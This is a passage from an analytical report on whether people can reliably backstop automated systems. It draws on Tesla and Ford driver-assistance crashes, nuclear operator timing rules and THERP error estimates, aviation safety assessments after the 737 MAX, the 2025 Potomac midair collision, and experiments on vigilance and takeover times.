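Tesla's better argument rests on crash rates, which it publishes for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per crash that sets off an airbag or similar device. If people crash less often with Autopilot on, the system may be saving lives even though some drivers neglect to supervise it.

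The comparison is weak because Tesla learns of crashes mainly from cars that set off such a device, and only if the car has a cellular signal and its antenna survives. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not heard about this way. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police, so comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe as others even if they were equally safe.

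Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids that error, but a difference in where people drive can still distort the result. Suppose cars crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and 2 times per million on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If highways account for 90 percent of the miles with Autopilot and 30 percent of the miles without it, the averages are:

with Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 crashes per million miles;

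without Autopilot: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55 crashes per million miles.

In this example, Autopilot looks more than twice as safe even though it makes no difference to safety. The gap would widen if drivers switched it off when traffic or weather got difficult. A fair comparison would have to match the roads, conditions, cars and drivers.

Even a fair comparison of accident rates would measure the car and driver together. A low rate could mean that drivers catch most failures, or that failures are rare and drivers miss most of them. Tesla could reasonably use a low rate to argue that Autopilot is safe overall, but not that drivers are attentive.

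### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, a driver using Autopilot in the Florida Keys bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

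Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict. It argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

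Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle innovation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit under Florida law.

The driver was careless, but drivers often drop their phones, and a safety assessment should expect some of them to reach for one while the car is steering. Autopilot was also operating on a road with a stop sign and a traffic light, which suggests cross traffic that it was not designed for. If Tesla had adopted the limits that the NTSB recommended in 2017, Autopilot might not have been available there.

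### Cameras in place of torque

A camera that follows the driver's head or eyes is closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor. Cadillac's Super Cruise already used one in 2018. Ford's BlueCruise also relies on a camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which drivers using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night.

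In San Antonio on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's navigation or entertainment screen. According to CarComplaints' article *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the driver received two alerts in the 30 seconds before the crash but did not brake or steer.

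Ford's system started a timer when the driver looked away, but a brief glance at the road reset it. If a camera gave an alert after 5 seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and glanced back for half a second would never get one, despite watching the road only 10 percent of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel almost 500 feet each time the driver looked away. The NTSB said monitoring systems should evaluate a driver's pattern of glances over a longer period.

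Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two people died. The driver was drunk and probably using her phone. The NTSB found that Ford's camera could not tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used her phone without an alert.

In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, as the lead car had in Culver City. A driver following another car may not see a stopped vehicle until the lead car moves away, which leaves less time to take over from a system that has not braked.

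Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is a weak defense of the safety assessment, because the equipment can work as designed while the driver misses the hazard. The Philadelphia crash is a poor example of ordinary inattention because it involved alcohol, but it is also foreseeable that some drivers will be drunk. According to Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise.

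Ford has since announced that drivers have covered one billion hands-free miles with the system (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The NTSB found that the data Ford collected from its cars did not directly include crash information such as airbag deployment, and that the company could be slow to learn of crashes. Without a reliable count of crashes, nobody can calculate a crash rate from the mileage, so the mileage alone is weak evidence of safety.

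### Rules and open investigations

The United States still had no performance standard for driver monitoring in March 2026, six years after the NTSB recommended one. The NTSB called the need urgent and noted that the European New Car Assessment Programme and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already used stricter tests. These organizations only rate cars, so a manufacturer can still sell a model that scores badly.

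NHTSA is still investigating Tesla's driver assistance, including Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that also requires constant driver supervision. According to Movemnt, after nine reported crashes the agency escalated its inquiry into how the system performs in conditions such as direct sunlight and bad weather, which could lead to a recall of more than three million cars. These conditions especially weaken the claim that the driver will catch the system's errors, because they can impair the cameras and the driver's view at the same time.

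In September 2026, NHTSA also opened an investigation into openpilot, a driver-assistance system made by comma.ai that owners can add to their cars. Five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

European countries use type approval, which means an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. By 2020, United Nations rules adopted there required lane-keeping systems to show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel and to sound an alarm after 30. Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe followed these limits, while its American software in 2018 could wait three minutes before the first warning. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, also requires driver-assistance systems to detect when drivers stop watching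 the road.

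## Rules and calculations for human response, and how well they predict

European rules set a number of seconds after which a car must warn a driver who is not holding the wheel. Nuclear engineers use fixed times to decide whether a safety assessment may count on a person. When they need more than a yes or no, they calculate the probability that the person will fail. Engineers can use both methods before a plant is built, because neither requires watching anyone attempt the task.

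### Fixed times for nuclear operators

Before the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators were already looking for a time criterion for operator actions. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the issue to 1978, when existing plants depended on operators to respond to certain events. The agency also wanted to decide whether designers should automate these actions. In some plants, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting fresh water to recirculating water that had already leaked out, and the size of the broken pipe determined how long they had.

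The American Nuclear Society's standard for operator response times is ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition gave designers simple timing rules, with deliberate safety margins, for deciding early in a project whether to assign an action to an operator or an automatic system, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, specifies how much time a plant must allow before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. It divides this time into one interval for diagnosis and another for the action, with an exception for plants that have performance data.

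Suppose the intervals for some failure are 10 minutes for diagnosis and 5 for the action. The designer may rely on the operator if the plant can survive 25 minutes after the alarm, but must automate the response if it can survive only 12, even if most operators would probably respond in time.

The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times. This is an improvement because a time that was realistic when the plant opened may become unrealistic as its equipment, procedures or staff change.

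Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use a rougher figure. Under ONR's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety systems should keep a plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without operators having to start, adjust or stop them. This protects against slow operators, but not against operators who intervene when they shouldn't, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

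A fixed time also cannot show that people will succeed once the time has passed. The Three Mile Island crew took 142 minutes to close the block valve, so an allowance of 30 minutes, or even two hours, would have been too short.

The NRC's guide NUREG-1852 covers actions that operators take by hand after a fire, such as opening a valve whose cables have burned. The plant has to demonstrate that a crew can finish the job with enough time left over to allow for conditions the demonstration can't reproduce, such as smoke or a less experienced crew. If a crew takes 12 minutes and 20 are available, the margin is 8 minutes. But people in a demonstration usually know roughly what is coming, so their times are better evidence of how fast they can carry out an action than of how fast they would diagnose the problem.

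### Calculating the chance of error

A time rule makes failure certain before the limit and impossible after it. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) uses probabilities instead. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann described it in a handbook they wrote for the NRC, published in 1983. The analyst follows these steps:

1. Divide the task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch.
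2. Look up a basic error probability for each step in the handbook's tables.
3. Adjust it for conditions such as stress.
4. Allow for dependence, meaning that one error can make another more likely.
5. Combine the results into a probability that the whole task fails.

For diagnosis, the handbook has a curve that depends mainly on time. These are some of its central estimates for a crew facing a single abnormal event:

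| Time since a clear signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Nearly certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a crew has 30 minutes after an alarm to isolate a leak, and the work itself takes 10. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, so the chance of failing to diagnose the leak is 0.01.

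The operator might also turn the wrong switch. If the basic probability is 0.003 and stress doubles it, the result is 0.006. A colleague is watching, but shares the operator's training and assumptions. For this "high" level of dependence, THERP puts the colleague's chance of missing the error at

(1 + 0.006) / 2 = 0.503.

The chance that the operator errs and the colleague misses it is therefore 0.006 × 0.503, or about 0.003. The whole task fails with probability

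0.01 + 0.99 × 0.003 = about 0.013, or 1 in 77.

One of THERP's strengths is that it accounts for dependence between errors. If the analyst had assumed that the two people err independently, the calculated chance of an uncorrected slip would have been more than 80 times smaller.

The result is very sensitive to the time estimate. If the work takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the crew has 10 minutes for diagnosis instead of 20, and the chance of failure rises from about 1 in 77 to about 1 in 10. The handbook also gives the value for 20 minutes of diagnosis an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in each direction. The curve came largely from expert judgment, not from counts of crews that succeeded and failed.

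THERP's estimate fits Three Mile Island badly. An hour into the accident, the crew still did not know that the relief valve was open. If the chance of that was 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing it even once in 100 such leaks would be only about 1 percent. In THERP's defense, the handbook allows higher values for events that operators have not practiced. But an analyst would have had to foresee that the instruments would mislead the crew, which the plant's designers had failed to do.

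### Predictions compared with real crews

The International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study and a later US study compared such predictions with the performance of licensed operators. In the international study, crews dealt with simulated emergencies at a research center in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts received descriptions of the same emergencies and predicted, without seeing the results, how likely crews were to fail and what would give them trouble. In the US study, which used a plant's own training simulator, several teams applied each method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

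Predictions for the same action differed widely. Even teams that used the same method disagreed, because they had to judge for themselves what the crew would notice and how confusing the situation would be. This is a serious problem for a safety assessment, because a company could get a lower error probability by hiring different analysts.

Neither study could show whether a very low estimate was correct, because even if 10 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Simulators are much more useful for identifying predictions that are far too optimistic and showing which part of a task causes trouble.

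### Aviation rules since the 737 MAX crashes

Aviation regulators have mostly avoided using probabilities of human error, even after the 737 MAX crashes. But the crashes increased the pressure on manufacturers to justify their assumptions about pilots, such as the four-second response time Boeing assumed.

The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments is less of a response to the crashes than readers might assume from its date. An advisory group finished the main recommendations behind it in May 2010, and European regulators had adopted most of them by January 2020. The rule's biggest change concerns hidden failures: manufacturers must now limit the chance that two failures combine into a catastrophe when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. The four NTSB recommendations that the FAA says the rule addresses were issued between 1999 and 2014.

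One of the four, relevant to backstop claims, is the NTSB's 2014 request that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training, so that manufacturers would fully identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA issued guidance on this with the 2024 rule, more than seven years after it approved the 737 MAX.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a more direct remedy, in which manufacturers would be expected to follow a documented process for checking their assumptions about crews and to keep traceable evidence. The proposal focuses on failures that a manufacturer grades as less severe because it assumes the crew will respond, as Boeing did with MCAS. It also covers how pilots recognize and diagnose a failure, which EASA considers a gap in existing guidance.

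According to FlightGlobal, EASA made the proposal because "most applicants do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that these assumptions are valid. Boeing's failure to test its assumptions about MCAS was therefore probably not unusual, even if the consequences were.

### The manufacturers' guides

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group, has a working group of human-factors specialists from its member companies. GAMA says that in 2023 the working group reviewed the reports on the 737 MAX and made 15 recommendations. Two of them led to guides, neither of which is mandatory.

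GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes how to look for pilot errors before an aircraft flies. A team with expertise in human factors, flying, system design and safety lists every task the crew performs with a piece of equipment. The team checks each task against a set of possible errors, such as acting too late, turning a knob too far or misreading a display. It grades the severity of each error twice, first with no protection and then with the aircraft's protections in place. If the grade falls from catastrophic to major, the team is relying heavily on those protections and should check them closely.

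The guide separates protections that limit the harm from an error from those that only make the error less likely. An interlock that stops pilots from raising the landing gear on the ground counts toward a lower severity grade, as does an alert that helps them correct a wrong setting, but a guard over a switch normally doesn't. For errors in normal conditions, GAMA recommends accepting a final severity grade of major or lower.

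Like the FAA, GAMA says that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew error. It argues that this kind of analysis can find errors that simulator tests miss, because rare errors may not appear in a test and warning the pilots about them would spoil the result. Two teams should reach similar results, but GAMA only asks the team doing the analysis to judge whether another team would agree. The human reliability studies suggest that manufacturers should have a second team repeat part of the analysis and compare the results.

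The method might also have missed part of the Lion Air accident. GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time and excludes skill-related errors in manual flying because the underlying regulation does. The crew of flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the last few corrections were insufficient. A team that considered only one insufficient correction could easily have judged it harmless.

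The second guide, GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), covers which pilots should take part in the tests. Regulators already expected manufacturers to use representative pilots, but GAMA found no detailed guidance on how to choose them. GAMA says pilots who work for airlines and other operators are generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft. It says manufacturers should also consider differences in experience, previous aircraft, language and body size.

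This would correct a clear fault in the 737 MAX tests, which relied on pilots who did not represent the aircraft's future crews. GAMA acknowledges that a representative group is expensive and hard to assemble. Because its guide is voluntary, manufacturers can still use their own test pilots, and the cost gives them a reason to do so.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342. Both aircraft fell into the Potomac River about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, and all 67 people on board died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists several causes, including a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation".

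Under visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. Controllers at this airport otherwise had to keep helicopters and airplanes 1.5 miles apart, or 500 feet apart in height. Visual separation had no minimum distance, so it let controllers keep a busy airport moving. Each time they used it, they relied on the backstop claim that the pilot had spotted the right aircraft and would keep avoiding it.

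About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet just south of a bridge, headed for runway 33. Static blocked the word "circling", which could have warned them that the jet would turn and approach from their left. Four other airplanes were approaching another runway, and through night-vision goggles they all looked like points of light. The instructor pilot replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and was probably looking at the wrong aircraft.

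About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet, but didn't tell them where to look. He then told them to pass behind it, but another blocked transmission hid most of that instruction. The instructor again reported the aircraft in sight. Only 5 to 7 percent of airplanes arriving from the south used runway 33, so the instructor had good reason to expect the jet to be heading for a different runway.

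His quick reply also matched local habits. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before seeing the traffic if he knew it was far away. Two months before the accident, reviewers heard a controller tell airline crews that a helicopter had them in sight before its crew had reported seeing them. Some pilots and controllers had come to use "in sight" to keep traffic moving, although it was supposed to show that a pilot had checked.

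The jet's crew had even less information. The controller never told them about the helicopter, and they could not hear its transmissions because it was on a different frequency. Their collision-avoidance system sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert 19 seconds before impact, without giving a direction. The system can also instruct pilots to climb or descend, but not close to the ground. Bramble (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that only one of five airline pilots investigators asked knew the altitude limit that applied.

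The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger, decide what to do and move out of the way. Subtracting this from the warning time shows how long the jet's crew had to find the helicopter, compared with what the NTSB calculated for a newer system that receives other aircraft's positions:

| Warning | Time before collision | Time left to search |
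|---|---|---|
| Actual warning in the jet | 19 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| Second warning from newer system | 35 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| First warning from newer system | 59 seconds | 46.5 seconds |

The actual warning came while the captain was turning toward the runway and the first officer was checking the approach. When investigators recreated this in a simulator, one crew rated the workload intolerable, even though the simulator was easier to fly than the real airplane in that night's gusts. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

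Pilots can't reliably spot other aircraft by looking out of the window, even in better conditions. The NTSB cites a 1991 model in which two aircraft approach each other at 120 knots by day and the pilots search without a warning. The chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft reaches 85 percent only 12 seconds before the collision, slightly less than the 12.5 seconds a typical pilot needs to escape. An Australian government report had already concluded in 1991 that searching without warnings should be only a last resort.

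The NTSB recommended, among other things, that the FAA require the newer warning technology and train controllers in the limits of visual separation. Simulations suggested that a newer collision-avoidance system, if allowed to issue orders down to 300 feet, would have cut the risk of a near miss in this encounter by more than 90 percent. But they assumed that pilots always obey such an order and begin responding within five seconds. This assumption is more plausible than Boeing's was, because the system tells pilots exactly what to do, but it still needs testing with busy crews close to the ground, where they have little room to maneuver.

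The FAA closed the relevant part of the helicopter route in March 2025, which removed one hazard without relying on anyone to see other aircraft. Many of the report's 50 recommendations remained open in July 2026. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), Homendy wrote that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps and urged Congress to agree on a final bill in September.

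### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

Supporters of human reliability calculations can argue that every safety assessment contains an estimate of human error, even if nobody writes it down. A THERP estimate of 1 in 77 may be wrong by a factor of ten, but it is almost certainly closer to the truth than the miss rate of zero implied by full credit. The analyst also has to list the steps and check whether there is enough time for each, which can reveal a bad design before anyone looks at the final number.

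People may mistake an estimated miss rate for a measurement. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 hours, and the target is at most one accident in 10 million hours. An analyst who estimates that people will miss 1 in 100 failures can report that the system just meets the target. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, the accident rate could be anywhere from one in a million hours to one in 100 million. The estimate therefore cannot show whether the system is safe enough, and a company under pressure to finish may be tempted to adjust it until the system passes.

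For visual separation near Washington, a rough estimate of how often pilots miss other aircraft would have been enough to show that the FAA should move the helicopter route. A miss rate of 15 percent is far too high when each miss can kill everyone on two aircraft, and even 5 percent would be too high. An engineer can apply the same check to any backstop claim by recalculating the accident rate with the highest plausible miss rate. If the system still meets its target, a rough estimate is enough. Otherwise, the engineer needs to measure how people respond or change the design so that it depends on them less.

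## Experiments on how pilots and drivers respond to rare failures

Psychologists have been measuring how well people detect rare events since the Second World War. Their results come from counting how many people succeeded or failed, unlike the nuclear engineers' diagnosis curve. But it is hard to make an experiment resemble a job in which almost nothing goes wrong.

### Watching for rare signals

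During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft sometimes missed the faint echo of a submarine, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long one person could usefully watch a screen. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, imitated the task with a blank clock face whose single pointer moved one step every second. About a dozen times each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. Each session lasted two hours.

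Participants missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25 percent in each half hour after that. The experiment is the classic demonstration of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. Performance declined much less when participants rested for half an hour between half-hour watches.

Later researchers have disagreed about the cause. Some think dull work lets the mind wander. Others think continuous watching is exhausting, which fits with participants usually rating it as demanding and stressful. Both explanations may be true. People who supervise automated driving struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, and their minds can wander even without a phone or other distractions.

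Mackworth's participants still saw about 24 signals an hour, far more often than a pilot or driver sees a serious failure. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in 2005 by asking people to find targets in images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. A company that tests its supervisors with frequent failures will therefore probably underestimate how often they would miss rare ones.

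### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practice emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. In 2013, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this practice carries over to emergencies that look different from the ones pilots practiced. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes their experiment.

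*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced a stall, an engine failure and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those in their training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in a form they had not met before.

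The pilots knew the procedures but mostly had trouble recognizing when to use them. A standard drill barely tests detection and diagnosis, because the pilot already knows what will fail. Training results used to support a backstop claim are therefore evidence only about the steps after diagnosis. Even for familiar emergencies, 18 successes out of 18 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 15 percent.

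Casner, with Geven and colleagues, also studied Bainbridge's concern that skills fade when a machine does the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, they asked 16 airline pilots to fly a 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Bainbridge seems to have been right that diagnostic skills fade, but too pessimistic about hand-flying, at least for these pilots.

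### How long pilots take

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring the FAA to take more account of human factors. As part of this work, researchers at a government laboratory looked for published data on pilots' response times and found little (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024, *Human Factors Information and Processes*). Manufacturers sometimes measure response times while developing new systems, but they treat the results as confidential.

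The table combines the main experiments in that review with a newer one in an Airbus A320 simulator.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Alert that requires immediate action (early 1980s) | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Order from a collision-avoidance system (1989) | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of order after a 40-second warning, several times in a session (1990) | Under 2 seconds on average |
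| Automation unexpectedly stops a descent (2015) | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who understood the problem |
| Unreliable airspeed, test pilots | 23 seconds on average |
| Unreliable airspeed, airline pilots | 43 seconds on average |

In the studies from the early 1980s, pilots took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. The total is at least twice the four seconds Boeing assumed for MCAS, and long enough for MCAS to move the stabilizer 2.2 to 2.5 degrees. The comparison is only approximate, because a pilot might notice a force on the control column sooner than a message. But pilots spent most of the time deciding what to do, and a stronger signal would shorten the decision only if it also made the problem clearer.

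The collision-avoidance results are the best evidence that pilots can respond quickly, since pilots following an instruction have little to diagnose. Even so, they took longer than normal to respond when the system reversed an instruction it had just given.

In the 2015 experiment, air traffic control told pilots to speed up and descend. The automation leveled the aircraft off to stop it from going too fast, and fewer than half the pilots worked out why and slowed down. When the researchers added a cue that the pilot's settings conflicted with the automation, all the pilots responded correctly. An average response time of 18 seconds would be misleading in a safety assessment, because most of the pilots without the cue never responded correctly.

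In the A320 study, which had only 16 participants, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*. This supports the objection that Boeing should not have relied on test pilots to represent its customers' crews. The ratio may not hold for other failures.

Cardosi and her colleagues warn that even good simulator data apply only to similar pilots, tasks and circumstances, and that performance in a simulator is a "best case". They also report that pilots who speak English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions when they had to work through technical wording in the emergency handbook. A manufacturer that sells aircraft worldwide won't detect this delay if it tests only native English speakers.

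### Startle and surprise

Pilots often say that a sudden failure both startled and surprised them, but researchers distinguish the two. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe. Either can occur alone, as when a loud noise startles someone who knew it was coming, or a pilot is surprised that an expected alert never sounded.

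Startle can disrupt simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, according to Diarra and colleagues, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. If a safety claim relies on someone diagnosing a failure within a few seconds, they may therefore have to do it when they are thinking least clearly.

The newest experiment suggests that startle is more disruptive than surprise, at least in the short term. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 professional pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot flew eight short flights, some with events such as lightning, an engine failure or cargo breaking loose. In one flight, a bird hit the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a continuous false stall warning.

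While flying, the pilots pressed a button once for each odd number they heard and twice for each even one. Slower answers indicated that the event was taking up more of their attention. Pilots who reported being more startled answered more slowly, but the researchers found no significant link between surprise and answering speed.

Surprise could still be harmful. The experiment measured how quickly pilots handled numbers during the first 28 seconds. It didn't test whether they understood the failure, and three of the six abnormal events required no intervention. Casner's pilots struggled mainly because the emergency did not look as they expected, which is closer to surprise.

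Training may help with both. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study by Gillen, an airline pilot, in which crews with targeted training handled both a high-altitude and a low-altitude scenario better. At high altitude, success depended most on whether the crew identified the problem. In other experiments, pilots trained with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with new ones. An assessment that relies on such training should test pilots on a failure they have not practiced.

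### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have collected far more data on drivers. Takeover time is the time from a warning, or from when a hazard becomes visible, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

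Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which helps to explain the range:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.3 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.2 seconds slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual warning | 1.4 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.0 second faster |
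| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.5 seconds faster |
| More time available | 1.4 seconds slower |

The figures for closed eyes, type of warning and anticipation come from five or fewer experiments each. The result for available time is plausible because drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control. A driver who responds slowly in a relaxed situation may therefore be able to respond faster. Some drivers under pressure braked or steered dangerously hard, so a fast response is not necessarily a good one.

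Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers in a simulated car driving itself at 70 mph. Their 26 participants either watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). A car at 70 mph travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds.

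Because nothing was urgent, the upper figure is little evidence of how quickly a driver could avoid a crash. It is more relevant to planned handovers, such as before a highway exit. If a manufacturer allowed 10 seconds because the average driver needs only a few, some drivers would not be ready. Drivers in the study who had been reading were slower than those who had been watching, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for the whole range of times.

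Most of these experiments don't test whether drivers notice that the car has failed to respond to a hazard, which is the hardest part of supervising a car like a Tesla. In 486 of the 520 averages that Zhang and her colleagues collected, the car alerted the driver to take over. A car can do that only if it detects that it has reached its limits. To give seven seconds' notice of an obstacle at 75 mph, it would have to detect the obstacle more than 750 feet away. In the fatal Autopilot crashes that the NTSB investigated, the cars gave no collision warning, so the drivers had to notice both the hazard and the car's failure to respond to it.

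### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Trent Victor and colleagues studied this kind of silent failure on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not avoid the object.

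Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. They crashed even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Many of these drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) looked more closely at this situation in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no faster than those who did not. Drivers who trusted the automation to avoid the obstacle responded later or not at all, and only drivers with high trust crashed.

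These results are a serious problem for driver monitoring, because torque sensors and cameras can detect where a driver's hands and eyes are, but not whether the driver has realized that the car is not going to brake. The estimated 37 percent miss rate for Uber's safety driver assumed that she would prevent 95 percent of collisions while attentive. If an attentive driver prevents only 72 percent, as on the test track, the miss rate rises to 52 percent.

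The 28 percent miss rate comes from drivers who all met one type of hazard, hidden by a car ahead until late, after half an hour of flawless automation. It should not be treated as a general rate, since drivers who had seen the car make mistakes would probably be more suspicious. But a stopped vehicle hidden by the car ahead is a common enough hazard that it featured in the Culver City crash and in both Ford crashes the NTSB investigated.

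### Watching owners on real roads

Laboratory participants use a car for an hour or two. MIT researchers led by Lex Fridman instead put cameras in the cars of 21 Tesla owners and studied about 18,900 occasions when Autopilot was switched off. Many of these followed a difficult situation, such as poor lane markings or a car cutting in. The researchers concluded in a 2019 paper that the owners had remained attentive enough to handle these situations.

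Other road studies found that drivers pay less attention when using automation. A later MIT analysis of 290 occasions when Tesla drivers turned off Autopilot found that they looked at the road less before taking over than after. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, and MIT studied 20 drivers for a month. By the end of the month, drivers whose cars could steer within the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

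These findings are compatible because the first study measured whether drivers coped with the problems they met, while the others measured where drivers looked and what they did with their hands. Drivers can look away more often and still cope if the problems develop slowly or the car makes enough mistakes to keep them wary. One Tesla owner quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* stopped using the automation for about a month after the car braked violently for no reason. Drivers get fewer such reminders as a system improves.

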